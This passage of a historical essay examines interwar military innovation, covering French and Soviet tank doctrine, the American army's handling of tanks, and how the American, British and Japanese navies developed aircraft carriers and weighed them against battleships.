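Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, challenged this arrangement in a 1934 book. He proposed six armored divisions, manned by 100,000 professional volunteers, that could strike across the border at once. Doughty argues that tying tanks to a professional army greatly harmed the cause of tanks. Léon Blum, the Socialist leader, called the plan a menace to peace. General Maxime Weygand, the army's commander designate and a supporter of mechanization, refused to have two armies "at any price". The French then argued about professional soldiers and paid less attention to what large armored units could do. Germany had something like de Gaulle's elite army in the 1920s because its enemies had imposed one, and those long-service volunteers later trained the mass army that Hitler raised.

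French doctrine also rested on calculations that nobody had tested properly. Unlike the British umpires, who had erred in favor of tanks, French staff officers overestimated anti-tank guns. Corum cites a French study of 1937 in which one 25 mm anti-tank gun destroyed 19 of 30 attacking tanks. The study assumed the gun could fire 15 rounds a minute and hit with a quarter of them at ranges up to 1,000 meters. Even if every hit destroyed a tank, the gun would have needed about five minutes of undisturbed firing. In 1940, according to Porch, its shells usually bounced off the heavier German tanks.

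Recent research makes the French army look less rigid. *Au contact. French tactics in the Maginot Line advance posts* (Passmore, 2026) shows that officers argued about initiative throughout the period. The instructions of 1936 kept methodical preparation for attacks on strong positions but preferred "sudden and brutal action" against weaker ones. In the winter of 1939–40, French infantry units on the frontier formed volunteer patrol groups, some of which carried out skillful ambushes. The Germans opposite them were often poorly trained reservists, and German commanders also disagreed about tactics. Passmore warns against judging the whole French army by its defeat on the Meuse, where some of the best German troops attacked.

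### The tanks of May 1940

France spent heavily on tanks from 1936, but the infantry and the cavalry ran separate programs. By May 1940 the cavalry had three light mechanized divisions, mixed formations similar to panzer divisions. The army's leaders approved heavier armored divisions only in December 1938, and the first formed in January 1940. Porch calculates that the armored and mechanized divisions had 960 of the army's 2,900 tanks. Most of the others served in separate battalions, often supporting the infantry.

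Doughty counts about 2,430 French tanks and 2,439 German ones on the western front. Other counts favor France, and a book review on Armorama, a modeling website, gives it an advantage of nearly two to one. About 60 percent of the German tanks were Panzer Is and IIs, which had machine guns or a 20 mm gun. The table gives approximate figures for the main types.

| Tank | Thickest armor | Main gun | Crew | Men in turret | Radio |
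|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Char B1 bis (French) | 60 mm | 75 mm in hull, 47 mm in turret | 4 | 1 | yes |
| Somua S35 (French) | 47 mm | 47 mm | 3 | 1 | in some |
| Renault R35 (French) | 43 mm | short 37 mm | 2 | 1 | rarely |
| Panzer IV (German) | 30 mm | short 75 mm | 5 | 3 | yes |
| Panzer III (German) | 30 mm | 37 mm | 5 | 3 | yes |
| Panzer II (German) | 15 mm, more on some | 20 mm | 3 | 1 | yes |
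| Panzer I (German) | 13 mm | machine guns | 2 | 1 | often receive only |

French tanks had better armor than German tanks and often better guns. But a French commander sat alone in his turret, where he had to load, aim and fire the gun while watching the ground and directing his crew, and often a platoon as well. In a Panzer III or IV, a gunner and a loader worked the gun, so the commander could keep watching and giving orders. French tanks also ran out of fuel quickly. The Char B1 bis could run for five hours at most.

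Radio increased the difference. The French armed forces spent about 0.15 percent of their budget on communications equipment between 1923 and 1939. Officers worried that the enemy would listen in. During the first winter of the war, the high command imposed radio silence, so units could not practice with the sets they had. Some tank commanders had to signal from the turret with small flags.

### Hannut, Gembloux and Sedan

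When Germany attacked on 10 May 1940, the French First Army moved into Belgium to hold the open country around Gembloux. It needed several days to dig in, so General René Prioux's Cavalry Corps, with two light mechanized divisions, went ahead to delay the Germans near Hannut. Theatrum Belli's *12 mai 1940 : bataille de Hannut* puts the paper strength of each division at 88 Somua tanks and 88 lighter Hotchkiss tanks, and notes that one division was only three months old and led mostly by reservists. The corps faced two panzer divisions with more than 600 tanks, most of them light.

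Prioux spread his tanks along a wide front, in and around the villages. At Crehen on 12 May, German tanks and dive-bombers attacked a French squadron, which lost 11 of its 20 tanks in three hours, according to Chemins de mémoire's *La bataille de la Dyle*. French counterattacks elsewhere went well, and German crews found that their 37 mm guns could do little to a Somua from the front. The next day the Germans massed both divisions against the newer French one. They could shift tanks, guns and aircraft toward a weak point by radio, while French squadrons often fought without knowing what was happening in the next village. The Germans broke through, and Prioux withdrew after losing about 100 tanks. The Germans also had many tanks knocked out, but they held the battlefield and could repair some of them.

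Prioux had still given the First Army the time it needed. When the same panzer corps attacked at Gembloux, French infantry and massed artillery threw it back. The Strategy Bridge's *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?* counts this as a French tactical victory. The methodical battle worked when the French had a few days to prepare and the enemy came from the expected direction.

At Sedan the French had neither advantage. On 13 May, after hours of bombing, German infantry and engineers crossed the Meuse against a division of older reservists. The French had two infantry regiments and two tank battalions nearby for a counterattack that night, before German tanks could cross in strength. But the local commander waited for orders from corps headquarters, and the troops moved up slowly on crowded roads. By the time they attacked the next morning, German tanks had crossed and reached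 the high ground.

French artillery had the same problem. On 31 May a captain near Dunkirk saw German infantry crossing a canal in boats, out of range of his own guns. He asked for heavier fire, but the barrage came the next day. The telephone system that controlled the guns depended on surveyed ground and unbroken wires, which the French didn't have in a fast retreat.

### A reasonable doctrine or a failure to learn?

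The best defense of the French army is that its doctrine suited its soldiers and its plan for a long war beside Britain, and that a risky German plan happened to strike its weakest point. The battle of Gembloux supports this. So does the decision of General Maurice Gamelin, the commander-in-chief, to send part of his mobile reserve, including an experienced mechanized division, toward the Netherlands. A different deployment might have saved France with the same doctrine.

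However, the German plan explains where the front broke, but not why the French took so long to respond. An army that intends to fight slowly still needs a force that can react quickly when the enemy moves fast, and France began to form its heavy armored divisions only months before it needed them. One-year conscription doesn't explain the lack of radios either, because trained career soldiers could have operated them, and the radio budget was so small that doubling or tripling it would have cost little. French doctrine was sensible in the 1920s, but by 1936 Germany had panzer divisions, and France could have tested its methods against them at little expense. Keeping the doctrine was defensible, but France was too conservative in failing to guard against its main weakness, and the failure did serious harm.

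Doughty's evidence complicates Posen's view that French politicians left the army alone, since they set the length of service and fought over de Gaulle's plan. Paul Reynaud, a conservative deputy, took the plan to parliament in 1935, much as Posen's theory would predict of a civilian alarmed by Germany. But republicans could not accept it. After 1936 the government supplied money without asking for a new doctrine, and de Gaulle complained that the new weapons completed the existing system without changing it. So Posen is right in the narrower sense that nobody outside the army made it rethink its doctrine.

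Parliament restored two-year service in 1935, which offers a rough test of Kier's argument about officers and one-year conscripts. Officers welcomed the change. As Kier's account would suggest, the 1936 instructions allowed more movement, but they kept most of the central control. Passmore's evidence also suggests that the French military did not have a single culture. When the infantry's journal opened a debate in 1936, most contributors, especially captains and lieutenants, wanted more independence for small units. Kier's description fits the generals better than these contributors.

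In his 2022 chapter, Porch criticizes the doctrine more than he did in his reply to Kier, and argues that the French army never agreed on what its tanks were for. Bad doctrine and bad execution overlap as explanations, since the army was slow at Sedan partly because its system had discouraged officers from acting without orders.

### The Soviet Union: deep battle and its reversal

Attackers in 1914–18 could usually capture the first trenches, but most were then defeated because the defender brought up reserves by rail faster than the attackers could advance on foot. To solve this problem, Vladimir Triandafillov, Mikhail Tukhachevsky and other Soviet theorists proposed attacking the whole depth of the defense at once, which they called deep battle. Some tanks would lead the infantry through the front line while others drove on to destroy the enemy's artillery. Aircraft would bomb reserves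 and railways, and paratroops would land behind the front. Large mechanized formations would then pass through the gap before the defender could close it. The Soviet army put these ideas into its 1936 field regulations.

The Soviet army's theory was probably the most complete of the period, and the army had the tanks to try it. Soviet factories built tanks based on British and American designs, and by the mid-1930s the army had roughly 10,000, far more than any other army. It formed its first mechanized corps in 1932, three years before Germany formed its first panzer divisions. But few of the tanks had radios, and many crews and staffs had too little training to control hundreds of vehicles on the move, so the army could not yet carry out the theory.

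In June 1937 Stalin had Tukhachevsky shot on a false charge of treason. The purge that followed removed tens of thousands of officers and killed most of the senior commanders, including three of the five marshals. Defending ideas linked to Tukhachevsky became dangerous.

Combat then seemed to show that the ideas were wrong. In the Spanish Civil War, Soviet tanks repeatedly left their infantry behind and lost heavily to anti-tank guns. Dmitry Pavlov, who had commanded tanks there, concluded that tanks should support the infantry. When the Soviet Union invaded eastern Poland in September 1939, its tank corps ran short of fuel and jammed the roads, even though opposition was weak. In November the army decided to break up the corps.

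The evidence was real but weak on the main question. In Spain the Soviets had fought with dozens of tanks at a time, alongside untrained partners, and their problems in Poland were supply and traffic, which an army can improve. In August 1939 Georgy Zhukov had used several tank and armored brigades to encircle a Japanese force at Khalkhin Gol, on the Mongolian border. An army with its best theorists still alive might have weighed that success against the failures. It might also have made the same decision, because observers elsewhere, who had no purge to fear, also read Spain as a victory for the anti-tank gun.

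The German and Soviet armies fought in Poland in the same month, and both found faults in their tank forces. The Soviets abolished their large formations, while the Germans kept theirs and worked on the faults. Over the winter, Germany turned its light divisions, which had proved too weak in tanks, into panzer divisions and drilled its attack units hard. After France fell, the Soviets reversed themselves again and began forming new mechanized corps, eventually 29 of them. Most still lacked trained crews, trucks, radios and modern tanks when Germany invaded in June 1941, and the Germans destroyed much of the force within weeks.

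### The United States: tanks by act of Congress

In the United States, Congress decided which branch would own tanks before the army had worked out how to use them. The National Defense Act of 1920 abolished the wartime Tank Corps and gave tanks to the infantry, whose leaders wanted them to accompany foot soldiers. When the cavalry acquired tanks in the 1930s, it had to call them "combat cars".

The American army did experiment with mechanized forces. Dwight Davis, the secretary of war, saw the British force in 1927 and ordered an American one, which assembled the next summer with worn-out wartime tanks and lasted three months. A second force, set up in 1930, lasted about a year. Douglas MacArthur, the chief of staff, then told each branch to mechanize on its own. Murray adds that money was short, that the promotion system did nothing for talented reformers, and that the distance between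 posts made large exercises difficult.

The US Army reorganized its tank forces in 1940. In May, during maneuvers in Louisiana, infantry tanks and the mechanized cavalry fought together as an improvised division while news of the French collapse arrived. On 10 July the War Department created the Armored Force under Adna Chaffee, a cavalryman who had argued for mechanization for years. The department formally designated the force an experiment, so it did not have to ask Congress to change the law.

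The delay hurt the United States less than it would have hurt France, because an ocean gave the army time to catch up. But having that time was a poor reason to disband small experimental units, which could have trained the officers the army needed. When American armor fought the Germans at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia in February 1943, its commanders scattered their units and lost heavily.

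## Aircraft carriers in the American, Japanese and British navies

While the US Army was disbanding its small tank forces, the US Navy was learning a good deal from one slow ship. Langley was a coal ship until the navy added a flight deck and commissioned it in March 1922 as the first American carrier. Britain then had more experience with carriers than any other country, and Japan was learning from British instructors. By 1941 the Americans and Japanese had carriers that could launch far more aircraft than the British ones, and the Japanese had learned to use six carriers together.

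### How a carrier worked

A carrier turns into the wind to launch aircraft, because the wind and the ship's speed both help lift them. The crew lines the planes up at the back of the deck, and the planes take off over the bow. They land over the stern, so a ship with one straight deck can't launch and land planes at the same time.

Landing was slow on early carriers because the crew had to move each plane below before the next could land. Langley's crew also had to use cranes to shift planes around below. Naval Gazing's *Carrier Operations Part 3* (2025) puts the interval between landings at three and a half minutes. At that rate, 36 planes would need more than two hours to land, and the last of them might run out of fuel. The ship would also have to keep steaming into the wind, perhaps away from its escorts.

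A carrier's striking power therefore depended on how many planes it could launch and recover as one group. Sending them out a few at a time let the defenders deal with each group separately.

### The Washington treaty and the battlecruiser hulls

In February 1922 five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, mainly to stop a race in building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty, printed as the Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), also limited carriers. Britain and the United States could each have 135,000 tons of them, Japan 81,000, and France and Italy 60,000 each. Each country could have two carriers of up to 33,000 tons, which it could build by converting capital ships it would otherwise have to scrap. No other carrier could exceed 27,000 tons. The treaty classed all existing carriers as experimental,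 so their owners could replace them at any time.

The Americans used the exception to convert two unfinished battlecruisers, Lexington and Saratoga, which entered service in late 1927. Each could carry more than 80 aircraft and reach 33 knots. Japan planned to convert the battlecruisers Akagi and Amagi, but the earthquake of September 1923 wrecked Amagi in the shipyard, so Japan converted the battleship Kaga instead.

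Both navies thus got large carriers partly by accident. The United States had 69,000 tons left, and in 1927 a navy board recommended spending it on five small carriers. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, points out that this plan could have left the Americans with a fleet of unsatisfactory ships. The navy built only one, Ranger, which was too small for the torpedo planes of the time, and then moved to the larger Yorktown class.

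### War games and the arithmetic of an air strike

The US Navy began studying carriers before it had a proper one. At the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, officers played war games, mostly against Japan, under detailed rules for movement, gunfire and damage. Admiral William Sims, who ran the college after the First World War, wanted the rules to match real data, so the teachers there wrote regularly to the navy's aviators. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2017) describes the games as the navy's laboratory. Exercises at sea supplied data for the rules, and ideas from the games went into the next exercises. The games were also cheap, and they could include aircraft that would not exist for several years.

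Hone, Friedman and Mandeles (2011) report in *Innovation in Carrier Aviation* that by the early 1920s the games had shown that a carrier, unlike a ship's guns, delivers its power in a "pulse".

Suppose two fleets exchange gunfire, and each ship still in action wears down the enemy at the same steady rate. The difference between the squares of the fleets' numbers then stays constant, a result named after the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. If ten ships fight eight, the larger fleet finishes with √(10² − 8²) = 6 ships. If the smaller fleet fires first and disables one ship before the others reply, it still loses, but the larger fleet finishes with √(9² − 8²), or about 4 ships.

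An air strike does its damage within minutes. Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, later described this kind of combat with what he called a salvo model. In simplified form, when *A* carriers attack *B* carriers, the number they put out of action is

(*αA* − *yB*) / *w*

where *α* is the number of hits each attacking carrier's planes would score if nobody resisted, *y* is the number of hits each defending carrier can prevent, and *w* is the number of hits needed to put a carrier out of action.

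In a battle of two carriers against three, with *α* = 6, *y* = 1 and *w* = 3 on both sides, the two can disable (2 × 6 − 3 × 1) / 3 = 3 carriers if they strike first. That is the whole enemy force, so it cannot strike back. If the three strike first, they could disable (3 × 6 − 2 × 1) / 3, or about five, which is more than the two they face. If both sides launch before either strike arrives, both lose all their carriers. The smaller side can therefore win outright by finding the enemy first, which it could not do with guns.

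The result depends heavily on the defense. If each of the three defenders could prevent four hits, the same first strike by two carriers would achieve nothing, since 2 × 6 − 3 × 4 = 0. But Hone and colleagues write that no navy knew in 1935 and 1936, or even in the spring of 1941, how to protect a carrier from a well-conducted strike.

The players at Newport used tables of hits and damage, not this equation, but they reached similar conclusions. They learned to launch as many planes as possible, to strike first and to aim for the enemy's carriers. According to Friedman, the games also showed that a campaign would use up pilots very quickly and that bombs would often put flight decks out of action. The navy prepared to train pilots in large numbers and designed decks that crews could repair quickly.

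### Langley under Joseph Reeves

Captain Joseph Reeves had headed the tactics department at Newport. In 1925 he took command of the aircraft squadrons of the Battle Fleet, the navy's main force in the Pacific, with Langley as his flagship. He was a battleship officer whose only aviation training was a course for observers. He told his pilots that "we must become a school before we can become an air force" (Sea History, 2022) and gave them a long list of questions that nobody could yet answer.

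Reeves wanted to know how many planes Langley could operate. His crews stretched wires across the deck to catch a hook on each landing plane. Farther forward they rigged a wire barrier. Once a plane had stopped, they lowered the barrier, let the plane roll past to park near the bow, and raised it again to protect the parked planes from any pilot who missed the wires. The crew therefore didn't have to take each plane below before the next one landed. Specialized teams in different colored shirts handled the hooks, the fuel and the repairs.

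The interval between landings fell to 90 seconds or less, so 36 planes could land in under an hour. Planes could also stay parked on deck, so the space below no longer limited how many the ship carried. Langley had 14 planes in the fleet exercise of early 1926. In May 1928 it launched 35 in a mock dawn raid on Hawaii, and Reeves pushed its capacity to 42. That increase roughly triples *α* in the salvo equation without adding a ship.

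The work was dangerous, and some experienced aviators objected. In August 1926 Reeves tried to break the record for landings in a day, although two of his senior fliers worried about how much the ship was pitching, and the pilots made 127 landings. In the U.S. Naval Institute's *Navy Spreads Its Golden Wings* (1961), an officer from one of the squadrons recalled that "no miracles occurred" under Reeves but that steady training gradually made the separate units work as one.

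Many aviators knew that Langley's planes could not lift bombs heavy enough to damage armored ships, which became possible only when stronger planes arrived after 1927 (Bamford 2022, *First Carrier to the Fleet*). In the 1926 exercise, the aviators made a mock attack on a cruiser and then played it down, partly to avoid annoying the admirals who commanded battleships.

### Saratoga's raid on the Panama Canal

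Every year the navy tested its ideas in large exercises called Fleet Problems. In the ninth, in January 1929, a Black force that included Saratoga had to disable the Panama Canal. A Blue force that included Lexington had to defend it, with help from army and navy planes based ashore.

Admiral William Pratt, who commanded the Black fleet, planned to approach from an unexpected direction, by way of the Galápagos Islands. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* explains that the budget did not provide enough fuel to send all his destroyers that way. Reeves, by now a rear admiral, suggested that Saratoga make the run at high speed with a single cruiser, Omaha, and Pratt agreed.

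Blue spread out its cruisers and destroyers to find the attackers two days before they could strike. On 25 January a mistaken report led Lexington to launch planes while Black's battleships were only 15 miles away, hidden in a squall. The battleships opened fire. They should have sunk Lexington, but the umpires wanted to keep the ship in the exercise, so they ruled it badly damaged and limited to 18 knots.

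Saratoga ran into Blue's patrol line the same day. Its force sank a destroyer, which had already radioed a warning, and then the cruiser Detroit. Omaha was running out of fuel, so Detroit was told to change sides and escort Saratoga. Detroit broke the rules by continuing to report to Blue, but Lexington was too slow to use the information.

Saratoga began launching 70 planes at 5:48 the next morning, 140 miles from the canal. They reached two sets of locks at about seven o'clock and took the defenders completely by surprise, and the umpires ruled the locks destroyed. Black lost no planes to enemy action, although several ran low on fuel and had to land and surrender. Blue's battleships then found Saratoga in fog and sank it in the exercise, and a submarine sank it again a little later.

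The raid was good evidence that a fast carrier could cover a long distance, launch a large group before dawn and surprise a defender who was expecting an attack. It was weaker evidence about what the bombs would do, since umpires decided the damage and a canal lock can't move out of the way as a ship can. It also showed how easily an enemy could catch a carrier. Admiral Henry Wiley, who commanded the whole fleet, worried about the danger to both carriers, while Pratt thought the canal was worth the loss of one. Pratt's view had more influence after he became the navy's professional head in 1930.

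Carriers fought each other in the next exercise, in March 1930. Blue had Saratoga and Langley, and its commander kept them on the defensive. Lexington's planes destroyed both carriers' flight decks, which kept them out of the main action, and then damaged several of Blue's battleships. Bamford reports that the commander's superiors criticized him for holding the carriers back. The result matched the salvo arithmetic almost exactly, since one carrier defeated two by striking first.

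### William Moffett's bureau and the 1926 law

The Bureau of Aeronautics gave Reeves the money, planes and protection he needed. Rear Admiral William Moffett ran it from its creation in 1921 until he died in an airship crash in 1933. The bureau wrote the requirements for new aircraft, drew up the navy's aviation budget, trained the aviators and had some say in their promotion. Because it controlled the budget, it could pay year after year for unglamorous things such as arresting gear and better engines. Van Tol thinks Moffett's twelve years in the job also gave him the standing to shield people like Reeves when something went wrong.

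An officer who chose flying also needed some prospect of senior command. In June 1926 Congress passed a law reserving command of air stations and flying units for qualified aviators. Carriers could also be commanded by naval aviation observers, according to a chronology on HistoryCentral. Hardly any pilots were senior enough to command a large ship in 1926, and the observers' course allowed experienced captains such as Reeves to qualify without becoming pilots. Others, including Ernest King, learned to fly in their forties.

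This supports Rosen's claim that an innovation needs a promotion path, but does not fit all of his theory. The navy could retrain senior officers instead of waiting for its lieutenants to become admirals. The law also came from outside the navy. It followed the advice of the Morrow Board, a civilian-led inquiry that President Calvin Coolidge set up after Billy Mitchell, an army airman, publicly attacked both services and demanded a separate air force.

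The bureau also kept replacing its aircraft. A torpedo plane designed in 1934 could carry a 1,000-pound torpedo 700 miles, while one designed in 1939 could carry 1,600 pounds for 1,200 miles. At that pace, a large stock of planes would soon have been out of date, and the board of senior officers that advised on the navy's ships recommended against building one up.

### What the Americans had not worked out

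In 1936 the navy still had not settled the role of fighters. Its doctrine called for controlling the air by destroying the enemy's carriers. Every fighter on deck took space from a bomber, and fighters were hardly faster than the bombers they were meant to catch. Reeves, who now commanded the fleet, demanded fighters that could shoot down other planes. Some officers in the bureau favored cutting back fighter squadrons until the dispute was settled.

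Reeves's own invention caused part of the difficulty. Planes parked at the bow made fast landings dangerous, because a heavy plane might jump the barrier and crash into them. The fleet therefore insisted on a landing speed of 65 miles an hour with the engine off, which ruled out the most powerful designs. Captain Sidney Kraus of the bureau saw this in 1937 and suggested testing heavier planes on deck, but Hone and colleagues found no sign that senior officers understood how much his idea would have changed carrier operations.

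Historians disagree about how well the games and exercises prepared the navy. Friedman thinks their contribution was enormous and perhaps decisive. He wrote his book for the navy's own history office, but he used all the surviving records of the senior course's games, whereas most earlier writers had used only a few. Jones (2026) is more skeptical in *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire*, arguing that official reports were cautious about the exercise raids and that in 1939 King was still warning against sustained carrier strikes. In the battles of 1942, American carriers fought alone or in loose pairs, and even in the spring of 1943 the navy had no settled guidance on how to operate several together.

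Van Tol found no record that Newport studied large groups of carriers in the 1930s. He finds this puzzling, since Reeves was in a position to ask for it. There had been few carriers to experiment with, but war games could get around that shortage. An article in the US Army War College's War Room (2025) adds that the games' rules exaggerated the power of battleship guns and underrated planes and torpedoes. Many officers at the time complained instead that the games favored technology that did not work yet. The rules changed over the years, so both criticisms may be right about different games.

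The Americans seem to have learned how to get the most out of one carrier and prepare for a long war, but not how to fight with several carriers together. The navy also never had to risk everything on aviation, because it kept battleships as its main force while it learned.

### Britain: a navy without its own aircraft

On 1 April 1918 the British government merged the navy's air service with the army's to create the Royal Air Force (RAF). From 1924 the planes on British carriers formed the Fleet Air Arm, which was part of the RAF, and naval officers who flew in it also held an RAF rank. In July 1937 the government accepted the advice of Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister for the coordination of defence, to return carrier aircraft to the navy. The handover took until May 1939, less than four months before the war began.

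Most of the officers who had experimented with carrier strikes in the First World War went to the RAF in 1918, and promotion there depended on a belief in strategic bombing. Van Tol argues that this is why the Royal Navy then had nobody like Moffett or Reeves. A young naval officer who wanted to become an admiral had little reason to fly. The RAF also consistently opposed putting more planes on carriers, because it would have had to pay for them from its own budget. It thought that flying from a ship was much like flying from land, and that ordinary ground staff could therefore serve as deck crew. British carriers did not have arresting gear as standard until the mid-1930s.

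Britain's first carriers were a separate problem, because it had built them before anyone knew what a carrier needed. The treaty allowed Britain to replace them, but it could not afford to. The navy therefore kept learning from ships that could operate only small air groups, and concluded that a carrier's job was to find the enemy fleet, slow it with torpedoes and spot for the battleships' guns.

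The table gives approximate figures for carriers of the late 1930s and early 1940s.

| Carrier | In service | Standard tons | Aircraft usually carried | Main protection for the planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yorktown (American) | 1937 | 20,000 | 70–80 | own fighters |
| Ark Royal (British) | 1938 | 22,000 | 50–60 | own fighters and guns |
| Illustrious (British) | 1940 | 23,000 | 33–36 | armored hangar |
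| Shokaku (Japanese) | 1941 | 26,000 | 72 | own fighters |

Illustrious carried about half as many planes as Yorktown because the British had enclosed its hangar in armor. The navy ordered the ship in 1937 on the assumption that it would fight in the North Sea and the Mediterranean, close to enemy airfields. A carrier in the Pacific might be able to strike and disappear, but in the Mediterranean it might face land-based bombers every day. British carriers had no radar when Illustrious was designed, so fighters would rarely get enough warning to climb and meet an attack. The navy thought it safer to put the planes below, drain their fuel, and rely on armor and guns. In the salvo equation, the British gave up some *α* to get a larger *w*.

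This trade-off was reasonable in those waters because neither Germany nor Italy had a working carrier, so the British had less need to strike first. In November 1940 only 21 planes from Illustrious put three Italian battleships out of action in harbor at Taranto. The following January, German dive-bombers hit Illustrious six times off Malta. It survived, but repairs took most of the year. By then the British had also begun to use radar to direct carrier fighters against Italian bombers, and the Americans adopted the method after trying it on Yorktown in the summer of 1941.

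The small air groups were a serious weakness against Japan. In April 1942 a British fleet with two armored carriers waited in the Indian Ocean for five Japanese carriers with roughly three times as many planes. The British commander had to avoid fighting by day, and the Japanese sank an older carrier and two heavy cruisers.

European conditions do not excuse the poor quality of British naval aircraft. The main British torpedo bomber of 1939 was a biplane that flew at about 140 miles an hour. When British carriers attacked oil plants in Sumatra in January 1945, only twelve of the 124 aircraft they used were British designs built in Britain, according to Hone and colleagues. Divided control is probably much to blame, since for two decades the service that ordered naval aircraft had more urgent uses for its money.

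### Japan: the massed strike and its price

The Japanese navy brought in British instructors in 1921 and completed the small carrier Hosho at the end of 1922. Unlike the British navy, it kept control of its own aircraft, including powerful land-based bombers. The Washington treaty limited its carrier tonnage to 60 percent of the American total, so its planners looked for ways to hit an American fleet before it could hit back.

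Range was one of those ways. If a Japanese strike could fly 50 or 100 miles farther than an American one, a well-handled Japanese force could attack while out of range of American aircraft. The Zero fighter of 1940 could fly about 1,900 miles with an extra fuel tank. Its designers achieved this partly by saving weight, which included leaving out self-sealing fuel tanks and armor for the pilot.

The Japanese navy also wanted very good pilots, even if that meant having few of them. Saburo Sakai, a fighter pilot, recalled in his memoirs that 1,500 men applied for his course in 1937, 70 were accepted, and 25 graduated. Many of the pilots who completed training then gained combat experience in China.

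In April 1941 Japan brought most of its carriers, which had served in pairs with different fleets, together in the First Air Fleet. Ozawa Jisaburo, an admiral who had commanded carriers, had argued that they could deliver a decisive blow only if their air groups trained together under one commander. In December six of them launched about 350 planes against Pearl Harbor in two waves. No other navy could have done this, and the Americans did not match it until late 1943.

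Massing the carriers let a strike deliver more hits, but an enemy who found one carrier had probably found the rest. The Japanese carriers were weak in defense because they had no radar in 1941 and their fighters had such poor radios that nobody could direct them once they were in the air. At Midway, on 4 June 1942, most of the defending fighters were at low altitude, attacking American torpedo planes, when dive-bombers arrived high above. Within minutes the bombers had set three carriers on fire, and fueled and armed planes in the enclosed hangars made the fires impossible to control. Dive-bombers set a fourth on fire that afternoon. Friedman notes that the three American carriers, which parked planes on deck as Reeves had taught, had about as many aircraft as the four Japanese ones.

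Japan had also tested the Midway plan in a war game. Japanese officers recalled that when the umpire ruled that American bombers had sunk two carriers, Admiral Ugaki Matome, who was presiding, reduced the number of hits and brought one of the ships back. They gave this account after the defeat, so it needs some caution. If it is accurate, war games did Japan little good because a senior officer could change an unwelcome result.

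The shortage of pilots had already hurt Japan a month earlier. Two of its best carriers, Shokaku and Zuikaku, missed Midway after fighting in the Battle of the Coral Sea in May. Only Shokaku was hit, though Friedman writes that damage kept both ships away. Zuikaku stayed behind because it had lost too many planes and crews, and the navy had no spare air group to give it. The Americans patched up Yorktown in three days after the same battle, filled out its air group with squadrons from Saratoga, and sent it to Midway.

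Relying on a small elite of pilots made sense if Japan won quickly, and Japan's leaders knew they could not match American industry in a long war. But they had no way to make the United States accept a short war, and training more pilots would have been a fairly inexpensive way to prepare for a long one. Japan lost about 110 carrier airmen at Midway and more than 140 at Santa Cruz in October 1942, where it sank an American carrier. The US Navy had 1,260 pilots in 1937, 4,112 in 1941 and nearly 50,000 by 1945.

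## Was it reasonable to keep the battleship first before 1941?

The American, British and Japanese navies all built carriers between the wars but still expected battleships to decide a war at sea. That belief has looked foolish since December 1941, when Japanese aircraft sank or damaged ten capital ships in three days. But naval aircraft improved so quickly that a view that fitted the evidence in 1925 could be badly out of date by 1940.

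### The sinking of the Ostfriesland

In 1920 Billy Mitchell, then deputy head of the US Army's air service, told Congress that his planes could sink any battleship in existence or any that could be built. The navy ran its own test that autumn on an old battleship, Indiana, and concluded that bombs were unlikely to destroy or disable a modern one. According to Air Force Magazine's *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008), photographs of the wrecked ship then reached the press, and it came out that the planes had dropped only dummy bombs filled with sand, while the navy had set off explosives on the ship separately. Under pressure from Congress, the navy agreed to joint tests with the army.

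The main target was Ostfriesland, a German battleship completed in 1911, which lay at anchor about 70 miles off Virginia with no crew and no working guns. The planes attacked in good weather on 20 and 21 July 1921, from 2,000 feet or lower. Captain Alfred Johnson of the navy directed the air operations. Johnson (1921), in *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, gives these figures:

| Size of bomb | Dropped | Direct hits |
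|---|---|---|
| 250 lb | 33 | 8 |
| 550 lb | 8 | 4 |
| 600 lb | 11 | 1 |
| 1,000 lb | 5 | 3 |
| 2,000 lb | 7 | 0 |

None of the sixteen bombs that hit Ostfriesland got through its armored deck. The bombs that fell alongside did more damage, because water transmits an explosion to the hull. By the second morning the ship was leaking, and nobody was aboard to pump it out. Mitchell had ordered his crews to aim the 2,000-pound bombs for near misses, and the ship sank 22 minutes after the first of them fell.

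The navy had wanted to inspect the damage after each kind of bomb, and it complained for years that Mitchell had spoiled the experiment. Mitchell reported that, if free to attack as he liked, he could have put each target ship out of service within ten minutes. The officers who observed the tests listed everything that had made the bombers' task easy but still concluded that the airplane was "a powerful weapon of offense". The Joint Army and Navy Board, a panel of senior officers from both services, said that battleships faced more danger because of aircraft but were not obsolete.

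Johnson's conclusion was more useful than either side's slogans because he said what would change his mind. At the time, only light planes could land on a carrier, and they could not carry a bomb that would seriously damage an armored ship. He wrote that ships more than 200 miles from shore would be in little danger until heavy bombers could fly from carriers.

### The admirals' case in 1925

In another of the 1921 tests, planes dropped 80 dummy bombs from 4,000 feet on the old battleship Iowa, which was moving slowly under radio control, and hit it twice. Mitchell had said before the tests that a target's speed made the airman's task easier, according to a February 1921 newspaper report on NavSource. The Iowa results suggest he was wrong, although Johnson pointed out that about 15 of the bombs would have hit a ship as large as Ostfriesland.

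In 1925 the navy's General Board, its panel of senior advisers, used these results in a report to the president that called the battleship "the element of ultimate force in the fleet". Time's *Direct Hits* summarizes the argument against bombers. A bomb dropped from 12,000 feet takes 28 seconds to fall, and in that time a ship making 21 knots travels almost 1,000 feet. A bomber that flies lower is more likely to hit, but anti-aircraft guns can reach it and its bomb arrives too slowly to pierce the deck. The British had dropped 114 bombs on their own radio-controlled ship, Agamemnon, from between 5,000 and 12,000 feet, and all of them missed.

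The board also had evidence about underwater explosions. In 1924 the navy had set off three large bombs and two torpedo warheads against the hull of the Washington, an unfinished modern battleship. The ship stayed afloat for four days with no pumps running, until another battleship sank it with 14-inch shells.

The board's reasoning about bombs held up well. During the war, bombers flying level at high altitude hardly ever hit a warship that was free to maneuver. But the board was much too confident about anti-aircraft guns, because it relied on tests in which gunners fired at a cloth sleeve towed by a plane. It also had little evidence about massed torpedo attacks, which sank most of the battleships that aircraft later destroyed at sea.

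The navy could have learned more about torpedoes. Mitchell had suggested a live torpedo attack on one of the 1921 targets, but the planners turned it down because they wanted to study bombs. Soon afterward, a navy squadron attacked four battleships steaming at 17 knots with practice torpedoes. Johnson recalled in his 1959 memoir, *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes*, that the squadron made "a fine score".

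### What a carrier plane could do

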